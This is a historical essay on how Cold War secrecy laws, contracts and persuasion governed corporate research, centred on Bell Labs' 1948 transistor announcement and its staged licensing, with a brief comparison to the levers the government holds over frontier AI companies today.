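# Corporate research laboratories under Cold War military secrecy, and the comparison with frontier AI companies

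## How military secrecy reached private laboratories

During the Cold War, private companies did much of the American research that the armed services cared about, in electronics, cryptography, computing and nuclear energy. The companies had good commercial reasons to announce and sell their discoveries, but the services sometimes had good reasons to keep them from the Soviet Union. Managers and officers therefore had to settle what a company would disclose, when, and to whom. They did so through contracts, criminal law, patent law, staff vetting and informal bargaining. Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models now face similar questions, which makes the older arrangements an obvious comparison.

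Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, was the most prominent of the Cold War laboratories. In late 1947, its physicists built the first transistor, a small solid device that amplifies electrical signals. Transistors later replaced vacuum tubes in almost all electronics.

### Bell Labs and its money

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) set up Bell Labs in 1925 and owned it jointly with Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its telephones and switching equipment. AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Public regulators oversaw its rates, and subscribers in effect paid for the research through their bills. According to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, this position gave the laboratory the size and financial strength to explore even the most remote parts of telecommunications. Mervin Kelly, who took over research there in 1936, used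 some of the money to hire young physicists who understood semiconductors, materials such as silicon and germanium that conduct electricity only under certain conditions. He hoped to replace the telephone network's mechanical relays with switches that had no moving parts. In 1940 he told his superiors not to expect immediate results for the business.

Who paid for research matters because several of the government's powers depended on it. The transistor was formally company work, and Mowery (2011) notes in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* that the Department of Defense did not directly fund it. But the company's own knowledge was already mixed with knowledge from war work. Bell Labs had worked heavily for the services from 1941 to 1945, and radar sets needed semiconductor crystals. The Bell chemist Russell Ohl tested more than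 a hundred materials, settled on silicon and had metallurgists purify it. According to Invention & Technology, his colleague John Pierce thought that nobody could have made a transistor without these advances in materials.

Secrecy also reached private laboratories early, partly through their own leaders. In June 1940 Frank Jewett, the president of Bell Labs, joined the National Defense Research Committee, a group of eight that President Franklin Roosevelt appointed to bring civilian scientists into weapons work. That August the committee adopted the Army's and Navy's rules for handling secrets. It made chief investigators sign secrecy pledges and told each person only what his task required. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, attributes the strictness to an effort to convince sceptical officers that civilian scientists could keep a secret.

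### Who could classify, and what

Classified information is information that the government has formally ordered people to keep from anyone without official permission to see it. In the late 1940s officials marked it Top Secret, Secret, Confidential or Restricted. The wartime definitions that Quist, in *Classification Under Executive Orders*, reproduces give a sense of the scale. Disclosure of Top Secret material would cause exceptionally grave danger to the nation, and disclosure of Secret material might endanger national security. A leak of Confidential material would merely impair the government's war effort. Restricted covered lesser matters, including information that officials graded low on purpose so that more people could work with it. (The Restricted level has nothing to do with Restricted Data, the legal name for secret nuclear information.)

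*Executive Order No. 8381*, which Roosevelt had signed in March 1940, was still in force in 1948. It listed three classification levels without defining them; Top Secret came into use by 1944, under an agreement with Britain. The power to classify lay mainly with the Secretary of War, the Secretary of the Navy and the people acting for them. The order covered "any commercial establishment engaged in the development or manufacture" of equipment for the Army or Navy. It also covered equipment still at the experimental stage, but only if the experiments were for one of the services and not on the company's own account.

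President Truman's *Executive Order 10104* (1950) added Top Secret to the list of classification levels and gave the Secretary of Defense and the new Air Force the same power to classify. In September 1951 Truman signed *Executive Order 10290*, which took effect a month later, defined all four levels and extended the system to every civilian department. It applied to "official information", meaning the government's own. Even a person who had produced classified information could not release it outside the executive branch without the agency's permission, which ruled out an argument that a contractor might have tried. On December 15, 1953, President Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10501* replaced Truman's second order, abolished the Restricted level and reduced the number of agencies that could classify. Quist counts 28 that lost the power altogether.

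None of these orders gave officials a general power to classify what a company discovered with its own money. President Carter made this limit explicit in a 1978 order, quoted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The order barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research unless it drew on classified information or the government had acquired a proprietary interest in it. This protection did not extend to patent secrecy.

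Such an order also had little force against a company by itself. Quist writes that an official who disobeyed it risked a reprimand or dismissal, but not a criminal charge. The government needed another way to bind companies.

### The government's levers over a company

Military secrecy usually reached private laboratories through a security clause in a contract. The clause applied once a company signed for classified work, and it covered the company's work under the contract and what the government told it during that work. In 1947 T. E. Cosgrove, of the Army's ordnance office, considered the clause so effective that he proposed holding off on other secrecy measures while a contractor's patent application was pending. The services' procurement rules also let them forbid a contractor to apply for a patent on anything classified Secret or higher. Contractors objected that this left them without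 a filing date, and that they could lose substantial rights by applying later, once the secrecy had been relaxed. The Navy's patent counsel told Congress in 1950 that the services had forbidden applications in a limited number of cases.

A contract clause did not cover separate research that the company had paid for, but that research could be closely related to secret military work. In February 1943 Bell Labs wrote to the Commissioner of Patents about one of its own patents, due to issue within weeks. The patent described an alternative to a circuit in a highly secret project that Bell Labs was developing for the Army's Signal Corps, and the company suggested that the commissioner might withdraw the patent and keep it secret. The House Committee on Government Operations points out that such a delay may have benefited a company by lengthening its patent protection, because the patent term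 started later while the company went on selling to the government.

The Espionage Act of 1917 made it a crime to pass national defence information to someone not entitled to it, if the person passing it had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. The Act applied regardless of who had paid for the information, so in principle it could cover a company's own results. Officials mostly used it to back up their own classification markings, and they printed a warning citing it on classified papers they gave to outsiders. For an unmarked company result, a prosecutor would have had to prove the connection to defence from scratch.

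It was also unclear whether the Act covered open publication. Five Supreme Court justices considered the question in 1971, in the case over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to a 1980 law review article, which the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted with its report, they read the ban on "communicating" defence information as not covering publication. A company lawyer giving advice in 1948 could not rely on that 1971 reading.

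Restricted Data worked differently, because the subject matter alone made it secret. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined it as all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the fuel for bombs and reactors), or generating power from that material. Such data was secret from the moment someone produced it, even if no official had stamped it, and only the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme, could release it. Anyone who disclosed it with reason to believe that this would harm the country faced up to ten years in prison, and anyone who did so intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. A company that invented something useful for making bomb fuel had sixty days to report it to the Commission or describe it in a patent application.

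Quist says that the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules covered even data that a company produced with its own money and no government help, and the Atomic Energy Commission took that view from 1947. Government lawyers were less sure. According to Richard Hewlett's history in the House Committee on Government Operations report, Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, objected in 1965 that Congress would surely have mentioned so drastic a step if it had intended one. In 1967 the New York City Bar Association called the legal basis "fragile". The government went to court against an unwilling private party only once, in 1979, over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. It won a preliminary injunction but dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. It therefore remained unclear how far the government's strongest statutory power extended to private research.

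When a company applied for a patent, the Commissioner of Patents could impose a secrecy order, which withheld the patent and forbade disclosure of the invention, no matter who had paid for it. This power came from a 1940 law that still applied in 1948 because the Second World War had not formally ended. Congress extended the power to peacetime in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. By then, about 3,400 orders were in force.

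The remaining method was persuasion. A request could cover any research, but the company was free to refuse. In 1940 physicists, mostly at universities, withheld papers on nuclear fission though no law required it. A measurement in one of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

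Later requests to businesses were somewhat less voluntary. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked the magazine *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. The publisher complied and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. Quist reports that in the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, and that all four did. In both cases the Commission could point to the Restricted Data law, and despite the doubts about that law, few managers would want to be the test case. AT&T had other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. It sold to the military, and from 1949 it was fighting a federal antitrust suit that Mowery calls a threat to its existence. In 1948 its managers worried that the armed services might classify the transistor, even though the company had paid for the research itself.

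### One result, three settings

Suppose that in 1948 a company chemist makes a metal membrane with pores so fine that light gas molecules pass through it faster than heavy ones.

In the first version, the company wanted cheap, pure hydrogen for its own furnaces and paid for everything. No officer can classify the result, because the work was not for the Army or Navy and used nothing secret. The company can submit a paper to a journal immediately, without having to show it to anyone first. If it applies for a patent, the commissioner can impose a secrecy order on the invention. An officer who hears about the membrane can ask the company to delay publication. A prosecutor could in theory invoke the Espionage Act, but would have to show how furnace hydrogen relates to national defence.

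Suppose instead that the Signal Corps paid for the same chemist's work on the same membrane, under a classified contract, because it wanted hydrogen for weather balloons. The Army can then mark the report Confidential or Secret and decide who reads it. The chemist may not be able to discuss it with a colleague at the next bench. If the company publishes the report anyway, it breaks its contract and risks prosecution over a document that carries an explicit warning. At the Secret level, the Army can even stop the company from applying for a patent.

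Finally, suppose the chemist was trying to separate the two main forms of uranium. A membrane like this is the core of gaseous diffusion, one of the processes that produced fuel for American bombs. The result is Restricted Data as soon as it exists, even if nobody has marked it as such. The company must report it, cannot patent it if it has no other use, and cannot publish it until the Commission agrees. If the company does the work under a Commission contract, nobody there may see the data until the FBI has investigated them and the Commission has approved them. If the company paid for the work itself, the Commission would claim the same control over publication, and the company could only hope that a court would agree with those who doubted the Commission had that power.

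If the furnace company published nothing for a year, and someone at the Commission then noticed that its membrane would also work on uranium, the Commission could argue that the company had been holding Restricted Data all along. This is plausible because in the 1960s Commission staff worried about companies that were developing non-nuclear products from technology with uses in classified work. They feared that releasing the information would help nuclear weapons to spread.

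### The levers today

A frontier AI company is a private firm that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Google belongs to Alphabet, a publicly traded company. Investors and staff own most of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a nonprofit foundation holds part of OpenAI. None of them is funded by a regulated telephone monopoly. The government still has all its earlier means of keeping private research secret: contract clauses, the Espionage Act, patent secrecy orders, persuasion and the Restricted Data category. Disclosing Restricted Data is still a crime under *42 U.S.C. § 2274*, and the Department of Energy now administers the category. Under rules from 1998, privately produced information counted as Restricted Data only if the energy secretary or deputy secretary personally decided that it did. According to Quist, the first such decision came in 2001 and concerned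 a laser process for separating isotopes. The category still covers only nuclear information, so it applies to an AI model only as far as the model contains or produces such information.

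## The military review of the transistor in 1948

On December 16, 1947, the Bell Labs physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made an amplifier by pressing two strips of gold foil against a small slab of germanium. *The Surface State Job* (Laws, 2022) describes how Brattain glued the foil to a plastic wedge and slit it along the tip with a razor blade, leaving two contacts a paper's width apart. According to the Computer History Museum's *1947*, a weak signal fed into one contact controlled the current through the other and came out up to 100 times stronger. A week later, company executives listened through headphones to speech amplified by the device.

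The first contact released "holes" into the germanium. A hole is a gap where an electron is missing, and it moves through the crystal like a positive charge. The second contact carried a negative voltage and drew the holes in, so any change in the input current produced a similar change in the output current. The device amplified the signal because the output circuit had a much higher resistance, so a change in current not much larger than the one at the input produced a far larger change in voltage. The device became known as the point-contact transistor, after its two metal contacts.

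Until then, radio, radar and the first electronic computers had depended on vacuum tubes for amplification. A tube heats a filament in a vacuum until it gives off electrons, which makes the tube bulky and liable to burn out, and means it uses a lot of power. Early computers filled large rooms and needed teams to replace dead tubes. The magazine *Electronics*, in *The Transistor* (1948), reported that a transistor drew about a tenth as much power as a flashlight bulb, and that designers could pack many of them into a computer without trouble from heat. The services had a similar problem with military aircraft, which Time's *The Versatile Midgets*, from about 1951, describes as carrying ever more tubes.

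The benefit for radar was less direct. The first transistors could amplify sound, video and the lower radio frequencies, but they worked only up to about 10 million cycles per second, far below the frequencies at which radar sets transmit. They were also noisier than tubes and could deliver only 25 thousandths of a watt. An officer who saw one in 1948 could easily picture a lighter field radio, but needed more trust to believe that transistors would be useful in radar and computing.

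### Six months inside the company

Bell Labs itself was the first to make the transistor secret, when its executive vice president, Mervin Kelly, declared it "Bell Labs confidential". Hoddeson (2002), in *The Break from Bell*, a chapter of a biography of Bardeen, says that Kelly was imitating the procedures of the Manhattan Project. The work went by the code name "surface states", after a topic in semiconductor physics on which the group had already published.

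Patents were the main reason for the delay. In Charles Weiner's interview *Walter Brattain* (1974), the fullest first-hand account of these months, Brattain explains that most countries that mattered gave an inventor some time to apply for a patent after publishing. In a few others, including, he thought, Argentina, somebody could listen to a talk and try to file first. Bell's lawyers usually ignored that risk, but not when a patent looked extremely important.

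Kelly therefore told Bardeen and Brattain to drop everything else and work on the patent applications. William Shockley, who led their group, wanted the patent to be based on his own earlier idea for an amplifier, but the lawyers found that Julius Lilienfeld had patented the principle in 1930. *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) uses notebooks and patent files to reconstruct what followed. Bell Labs filed four applications on February 26, 1948, including one for the point-contact transistor, which it revised and refiled on June 17. On June 26 it applied for a patent on the junction transistor, which Shockley had conceived in January. This device was made of differently treated semiconductor layers and needed no delicate metal points.

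Quite a few people inside Bell Labs knew about the transistor. A group that included the engineer H. S. Black began making and measuring transistors almost at once. The chemist Gordon Teal later recalled that for some months management told only the people it had assigned to the project; Brattain replied that it had assigned a large number. By May 6 there were so many reports that managers, who had relied on word of mouth, wrote down rules about who should get copies. The same month, a committee organized by Ralph Bown, the director of research, asked executives and technical staff to vote on a name. Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor* lists "Iotatron" among the options. The voters chose "transistor", which John Pierce had suggested.

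Waiting was risky because a group under Karl Lark-Horovitz at Purdue University was studying the same material and had already observed effects caused by holes. Bray (1997), a former member of the group, writes that Bardeen and Brattain knew about the Purdue work and feared that it would also lead to the transistor. In January 1948 another Purdue physicist, Seymour Benzer, told Brattain in a conference corridor that somebody ought to put a second point contact close to the first and measure what happened. Brattain, who had already done this, said it might be a very good experiment and walked away.

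In the 1930s a cautious manager, Oliver Buckley, had held up an article on Brattain's copper-oxide research for about five years. During the same period Walter Schottky, a physicist at a German electrical company, repeatedly published results before Brattain and his colleague could.

### A week's notice

The armed services had paid for none of the transistor work, so Bell Labs had no contractual duty to show it to them. Brattain told Weiner that the company felt obliged to inform the Defense Department anyway, because the device had military uses. He also admitted that the company had a more practical reason, since the services could have complained if they had first learned of the transistor from the newspapers, and Bell Labs very much wanted to avoid classification.

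On June 23, 1948, Bown demonstrated the transistor to a group of officers. According to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999), he told them that he would give the same demonstration to the press the following week. He did not ask for permission. Brattain said that the laboratory had thought this out very thoroughly. If it had asked whether the device should be secret, the officers would have been afraid to say no, because anyone who did would have been responsible for the consequences. Because Bell Labs gave them a date instead, publication would go ahead unless an officer raised the matter himself and got a decision within a week.

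PBS reports that the officers discussed whether to classify the transistor once they were back at their offices. Some thought the services should keep it secret at least until people better understood what it could do, but in the end nobody told Bell Labs to stop.

The military did raise one objection, which was about credit. Brattain recalled that almost immediately after the demonstration, Bell Labs heard that a researcher in a military laboratory had something similar and that the military wanted to join in the press announcement. Bown and Shockley hurried to the Washington area to meet the man and his superiors, and Shockley quickly showed them that the researcher did not have a transistor. Brattain did not name the laboratory, but in the Associated Press' *It's Been 40 Years Since the Age of Transistors Was Quietly Launched* (1987), Shockley identified it as the Naval Research Laboratory,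 whose scientists had mistakenly thought they had accomplished the same thing. The claim may have helped Bell Labs, because the military could hardly insist on secrecy after asking to join the announcement.

The announcement went ahead in New York on June 30. Bown amplified his voice for an audience holding telephone receivers, and the company showed a radio with no tubes. The *New York Times* gave the story four and a half inches at the bottom of page 46.

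### How well the story holds up

The dates are reliable except for one PBS error. PBS heads its account of the demonstration "June 23, 1949", but the transistor had been public for almost a year by then, and PBS's *The Big Announcement* (1999) dates the press conference to June 30, 1948. The first PBS page also calls Kelly the president of Bell Labs. Riordan and Hoddeson list him as executive vice president in 1945, and Brattain remembered him holding the same post a few years after the announcement. He became president only later. *The Big Announcement* also wrongly says that Bell Labs had "received" its patents by the time of the announcement. The patent on the point-contact transistor was not issued until October 3, 1950.

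The reasoning behind the demonstration is harder to check, because it comes mostly from Brattain, speaking 26 years later. His memory was good, but he placed Benzer at the press conference, in the auditorium at Murray Hill, New Jersey. The press conference was in New York, and according to PBS, Benzer attended a separate demonstration for scientists on July 20. Brattain seems to have merged the two events. He also does not say that he went to Washington, so his account of the meeting there is probably second-hand. Shockley did attend, but he was recalling it 39 years later. The two men agree on the main points: a military laboratory made an incorrect claim and wanted a share of the announcement.

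There is even less evidence of what the officers said among themselves. PBS names no officer who took part, and the only source it lists is *Crystal Fire*, Riordan and Hoddeson's book on the invention. A participant in an online mailing-list thread, Brace's *Anniversary of transistor day*, paraphrases that book as saying that Harold Zahl of the Army Signal Corps played a key part in keeping the Army from making the transistor secret. Zahl was well placed to do this, since he became director of research at the Corps' laboratories in 1948, according to Petersen (1991), but a paraphrase on a mailing list is weak evidence. There may be better evidence in the Bell Labs case files from 1947 to 1949 listed in the American Institute of Physics' *Michael Riordan's research materials for "Crystal Fire"* (2015), though a company's files would not necessarily record an argument inside the Pentagon.

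The sources also directly conflict on whether the services answered. According to Hoddeson's biography of Bardeen, Bell Labs felt obliged to get a military release. Bardeen and Brattain asked the editor of the *Physical Review* to hold their paper until the company officially heard that the device would stay unclassified, and they were relieved to hear this in June. PBS says that nobody said a word. Hoddeson co-wrote both the biography and the book PBS drew on, so the conflict is not simply between two historians.

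The two versions may be closer than they look. Riordan and Hoddeson say the paper was sent on June 25, two days after the demonstration. If that is right, the editor had to wait only a few days for the all-clear. Bell Labs could have avoided asking the question and still told the journal to print nothing until the week had passed. Bown and Shockley may also have got a clear answer in Washington, where they were already talking to senior people. It seems safe to say that Bell Labs gave the services notice and a date, and that the services let the date pass, but it is uncertain whether they gave any reply.

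### Could the services have stopped it?

The military reviewers probably could not have classified the transistor under the executive order then in force, because Bell Labs had done the work on its own account. Purdue had developed the transistor's type of germanium for the wartime radar programme, so an officer might have argued that the device grew out of war research. That would have been an awkward argument in 1948, when anyone could buy a textbook on the crystal detectors used in radar.

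A patent secrecy order was a more serious threat, and private funding did not rule one out. The application for the point-contact transistor had been at the Patent Office since February, and Bell Labs already had experience with patent secrecy. Soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, Shockley and his colleague James Fisk had calculated how much uranium a reactor would need, and Western Electric had applied for a patent on their design. Brattain told Weiner that the application went into a "secrecy file" with others on the subject. When officials opened the file after the war, Shockley and Fisk had the earliest date. Western Electric withdrew the application, partly because it thought the credit belonged to the people who had actually done the work.

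The services therefore had a legal route, but they would have needed to persuade the Commissioner of Patents to act within days. They might also have been too late to keep the details in the country. In *The Early Days of the Transistor, 1946 to 1951*, Bardeen says the company had filed patent applications worldwide before the announcement. If some of those went out before June 23, when the officers first saw the device, foreign patent offices already had a description of it. Informal pressure would have been quicker. Brattain was sure Bell Labs would have tried to fight classification, but he was a research physicist and would not have made that decision. Executives who sold equipment to the services might have been more willing to agree.

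It is also unclear how long secrecy would have delayed others. In Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker were working on a very similar germanium device. They applied for a patent on August 13, 1948, six weeks after the press conference, so the filing date alone does not show that they would have succeeded without the news from New York. Brattain, who was not a neutral judge, later tested some French devices and called them junk. But the historian Kai Handel, whom Hoddeson quotes, thinks that any laboratory with high-purity germanium and experience of point contacts would probably have tried placing two contacts close together. Shockley guessed in 1987 that without him the transistor would have been delayed by less than five years.

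### What the July papers gave away

The *Physical Review* published three short papers by the Bell Labs physicists in its July 15 issue. The most important, "The Transistor, a Semi-Conductor Triode", explained that much of the current from the first contact consisted of holes. The Purdue group had lacked this idea, and Bray later said that after reading the paper he could explain everything his group had seen.

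In September, *Electronics* gave its readers most of what they needed to build a transistor. It printed a cutaway drawing and gave the thickness of the wires, the distance between them (about two thousandths of an inch) and the voltages to apply. The germanium was a kind already sold in diodes, which cost $1.20 each. According to Brattain, radio amateurs bought diodes and turned them into transistors.

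The July papers left out the junction transistor, which became far more important commercially. They also left out an experiment that John Shive had described at a closed meeting in February. Shive had put the two contacts on opposite faces of a thin wedge of germanium, and the device still worked, so the holes had to be travelling through the body of the crystal. Bardeen and Brattain wrote in their paper that some holes might do this but that most moved in a thin layer at the surface. *Electronics* reported that holes did not flow into the body at all. Shive's result and Shockley's theory of the junction transistor appeared only in 1949.

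Patents and unfinished work are enough to explain these gaps without a request from the military. Bell Labs applied for the junction patent the day after it sent off the two papers by Bardeen and Brattain, and Shockley had yet to work out the theory in detail. The company also had no working method to hide. Good junction transistors needed large single crystals of germanium, and Shockley had ignored Teal's advice to use them. Teal got a little support for the idea late in 1949 and, with his colleague Morgan Sparks, made the first practical junction transistor in April 1950.

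## How Bell Labs released transistor knowledge in stages

Bell Labs announced the transistor in June 1948, a week after telling the armed services about it. It explained what the device was and what it could do, but revealed much less about how to make one. Over the next few years it shared this practical knowledge first with military users and their contractors, then with companies that bought a licence, and finally with the general public. This allowed Bell Labs to publish some of the technology while it sold or withheld the rest.

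### Working from the published papers

A radio amateur could turn a diode into an amplifier, but a manufacturer needed thousands of transistors that all behaved alike. Hughes Aircraft, a Californian military contractor, tried to make such transistors without help from Bell Labs. *Duplicating Ma Bell's Cooking*, by McMahon, who later worked at Hughes as a research engineer, describes the attempt. In April 1949 Hughes hired Sanford Barnes to copy a Bell design in which the two contact wires touched the germanium from opposite sides. Barnes's only guide to making it was a two-paragraph passage in a Bell magazine. He had no large single crystals, so he took slices of ordinary ingots, which consist of many small crystals, ground them thin and searched for areas made of a single crystal. He sawed these out as small chips, milled a dimple into each face and moved the wires around until he found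 a spot that worked. Hughes suspended the project after six months.

Companies with more experience with germanium got further. Burgess (2011), in a history of Texas Instruments, reports that Sylvania, Raytheon and General Electric all had their own point-contact transistors by 1951. General Electric had also invented a new way to make junction transistors, which it presented at a conference in June 1951 where Bell Labs discussed its own junction transistor. By then it was too late to keep the existence or basic design of either type secret. But Bell Labs still led in know-how, the practical skill of growing good crystals and attaching wires to them so that each transistor worked as well as the last.

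### Pressure from both sides

According to Burgess, the Korean War, which began in June 1950, made the armed services favour secrecy. But the services also wanted several companies to be able to supply them, and those companies would have to learn things the services preferred to keep secret. Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor* attributes the growing demand for licences to both the military and rival electronics firms.

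AT&T also faced an antitrust suit, which the Department of Justice had filed in January 1949 to break up the company. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021), an economic study of the transistor licences, reports that AT&T owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones. Its managers did not want to draw attention to this market power by charging high prices for the transistor, and refusing to license it would have looked worse. PBS's *Deciding to Share* (1999) says that Mervin Kelly, by then president of Bell Labs, wanted to show that the company shared its inventions willingly, before a court could order it to.

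Some people at Bell Labs thought sharing was good business anyway. Jack Morton, the engineer in charge of transistor development, argued that AT&T would benefit from advances other companies made. This was plausible because AT&T could use better and cheaper transistors in its telephone network no matter who improved them. Morton told an interviewer in 1968 that if the transistor was as big as he and his colleagues thought, "we couldn't keep it to ourselves". Kelly also thought the best way to improve the transistor was to get other laboratories to work on it.

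It is hard to say how much this argument mattered at the time. Morton was speaking 16 years after the first licences, and the internal memos that Nagler and colleagues cite were written about a decade after them. By then the antitrust case was over and the semiconductor industry was flourishing, so hindsight may have made the policy look far-sighted. But both motives gave AT&T a reason to license the transistor widely. The main obstacle was the military services' wish for secrecy.

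### September 1951: what transistors could do

Bell Labs held its first transistor symposium at Murray Hill from September 17 to 21, 1951. The company's own report, *1951 Transistor Symposium* (Bell Telephone Record, 1951), counts nearly 300 guests. More than 100 came from the Army, Navy, Air Force and other government agencies, and nearly 100 came from companies that represented most of the American electronics industry. The rest included people from about twenty universities. The companies were invited through the military services, which Bell Labs had asked to nominate people from their own ranks and from contractors whose work would benefit.

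The Record calls the material "restricted", presumably meaning the lowest level of classification. Everyone present had to be an American citizen or have specific clearance from the services, a fairly light precaution because citizens needed no clearance. The services were in a stronger legal position than in 1948 because they were now paying for some of the work. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for *The Transistor*, a 792-page book that Bell Labs compiled to accompany the talks, lists what appears to be an Army Signal Corps contract number.

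Kelly told the guests that he wanted circuit and systems engineers to explore uses for the transistor, particularly in military projects. The programme's 24 items covered semiconductor physics, the behaviour of both kinds of transistor, and circuits for amplifiers, oscillators and computers, but not manufacture. McMahon attended for Hughes and summarised his notes in *The Great Transistor Symposium of 1951* (1990). Robert Ryder explained that junction transistors were best for quiet, low-power amplifiers at low frequencies, while point-contact transistors were better at high frequencies and as switches. J. H. Felker described parts of a computer that had run for over a year without a failure, which fascinated McMahon because Hughes also built computers and control systems.

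With this information, an engineer could design a missile computer around transistors that somebody else had made. The book gave similar information. A data sheet from it, reprinted with McMahon's article on the Hughes copies, gives the maximum voltage and power for an experimental junction transistor and includes advice to grip the wires with flat-nosed pliers while soldering, to keep heat away from the device. But the visitors from Hughes saw very little of the laboratories where Bell made its transistors, because Hughes did not yet have a licence. PBS's *Sharing the Technology* (1999) says that the guests left impressed by the transistor's possibilities but hardly knew how to make one.

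McMahon remembered paying $25,000 for admission and the book. Most of the guests cannot have paid that to attend, since over 100 of them worked for the government, and Hughes probably did not either. According to an AT&T list reproduced in EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75*, Hughes signed its licence in April 1952, and a licence cost $25,000. McMahon seems to have remembered the licence fee as the price of admission.

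### What $25,000 bought

The junction transistor patent was issued on September 25, 1951, four days after the symposium ended, and Bell then began offering licences on the same terms for everyone. Each company paid a $25,000 advance (about $245,000 in today's money, according to Nagler and colleagues), which was non-refundable but counted towards future royalties. Royalties were 5% of the transistor's net selling price until Bell cut the rate to 2% in 1953, so the advance initially covered royalties on the first $500,000 of sales. Bell waived royalties on transistors for hearing aids in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on such devices.

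Anyone could already read Bell's main transistor patents, which the Patent Office had published in 1950 and 1951. A licence gave a company the legal right to use them and, just as important for a newcomer, a place at a second symposium where Bell Labs would teach companies how to manufacture transistors.

This arrangement gave each side enough of what it wanted. The services gained new suppliers, and Bell would teach the methods directly only to companies that had signed with Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary. AT&T could tell the Department of Justice that it offered its most important invention on standard terms. But nobody could expect dozens of competing companies to keep the methods secret for long, so the services were in effect accepting that secrecy would only delay their spread.

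The military also accepted that foreigners would learn the methods. Burgess says it eventually agreed that Bell could license anyone in a NATO country. The actual rule must have been looser, because Ericsson of Sweden and Siemens & Halske of West Germany both signed in April 1952, when neither country belonged to NATO. Sony, in Japan, took a licence in 1953. Either the military made exceptions, or "NATO" was shorthand for friendly countries in general.

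### Texas Instruments waits for a licence

In 1948 Texas Instruments was still Geophysical Service Inc., a Dallas company that had made instruments for oil exploration and was moving into military electronics. Its chief engineer, Bob Olsen, wrote to Bell Labs for technical data and samples as soon as he heard about the transistor. On July 29 Bell Labs replied that the only technical information available was in that month's *Physical Review* and it had no samples yet. Bell Labs sent two transistors in October.

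They were fragile and did not last as long as Bell had suggested. But over the next two years Patrick Haggerty, who ran the company's laboratory and manufacturing divisions, became convinced that semiconductors would transform electronics. Haggerty, Olsen and the vice president, Erik Jonsson, repeatedly asked Western Electric for a licence through 1951, without success. Jonsson recalled in 1980 that Western Electric had told them, "This business is not for you."

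Texas Instruments may have had to wait for a licence partly because Western Electric doubted that a small Texan company could make transistors, as Jonsson's story suggests, but other companies had to wait too. AT&T's list shows no licences signed before February 1952, when twelve companies signed, including Texas Instruments and Raytheon, which was already making transistors. The delay was therefore probably mainly due to AT&T and the services not having settled their policy. However, the list comes from a 1982 letter and may leave out earlier agreements.

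In March 1952 Jonsson told employees that the company had "finally" bought its licence. The first order for its transistors arrived on December 30, when a watch company bought ten for $100. The 5% royalty on that sale was $5, which counted against the $25,000 advance.

### April 1952: how to make them

The second symposium began on April 21, 1952. Over 100 people attended, and this time Bell Labs taught them how to make transistors. After the sessions at Murray Hill, the attendees visited the Western Electric factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania, which had been producing point-contact transistors since October 1951.

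One of the methods they learned was zone refining, which Bell Labs had kept to itself for almost two years. William Pfann, a chemical engineer there, had developed it to purify germanium. Computer History Museum's *1951* describes how he passed a long tube of germanium through a series of heating coils. Each coil melted a short section, which solidified again as it moved on. The impurities tended to stay in the molten part, so the molten zones carried them towards the end of the tube, and repeating the process made the germanium purer each time. Manufacturers could then add small, known amounts of impurities to control how the material conducted. Without such pure germanium, a company that understood the theory of the junction transistor could still get poor results. Bell Labs had both commercial and military reasons to keep the method secret, and it is not clear which mattered more.

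Visitors also saw Bell's crystal-growing machine. An operator lowered a seed crystal into molten germanium and slowly pulled it out while it turned, so that a larger crystal formed beneath it. To make the layers of a junction transistor, the operator dropped impurities into the melt at exactly the right moments. Boyd Cornelison of Texas Instruments went back to his hotel room that night and drew the machine from memory in his notebook. His company built its own version and pulled its first crystal in June, using a seed that Bell had supplied. By August it was making point-contact transistors. Three years earlier, Hughes had studied the published papers for six months without producing anything it could manufacture.

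Even so, a licence did not make manufacture easy. Hughes bought one too, and Bell gave it finished bars of layered germanium, so it only had to attach the wires. McMahon, who did this work, calls the first results "Real bad!" His team eventually made transistors that worked well, and some months later could make them from its own germanium, but it never put them into production. He concluded that even specific written instructions were usually not enough to reproduce a semiconductor device.

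Hiring from Bell Labs was a more reliable way to get this knowledge. In late 1952 Haggerty persuaded Gordon Teal, who had championed single crystals at Bell, to run research at Texas Instruments. Teal had already been helping the company. John Saby, who had invented General Electric's junction transistor, complained that Teal published papers on growing crystals but never disclosed many of the details needed to do it.

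Opinions of the symposia differed. Mark Shepherd of Texas Instruments found the April one "very open and really very helpful". Burgess contrasts this with a complaint from Stuart Seeley of RCA, who said Bell had put people on hard chairs and thrown theory at them until they were exhausted. But Seeley may have been complaining about the September 1951 event, since Bell offered theory there and RCA is not on the 1952 attendance list.

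### How many companies, and how many days

EEJournal found that published counts of the companies at the April symposium range from 20 to 40. The official Bell Labs history gives the highest figure, 40, made up of 26 American and 14 foreign licensees. AT&T's 1952 attendance list names 37 companies, 25 American and 12 foreign. It also names four people without a company, who might account for the difference of three. Five of the 37 companies were subsidiaries of International Telephone and Telegraph, so the list includes 33 separate businesses if those five are counted as one. PBS gives a total of 26 American and foreign companies, probably because someone mistook the official history's American count for the overall total.

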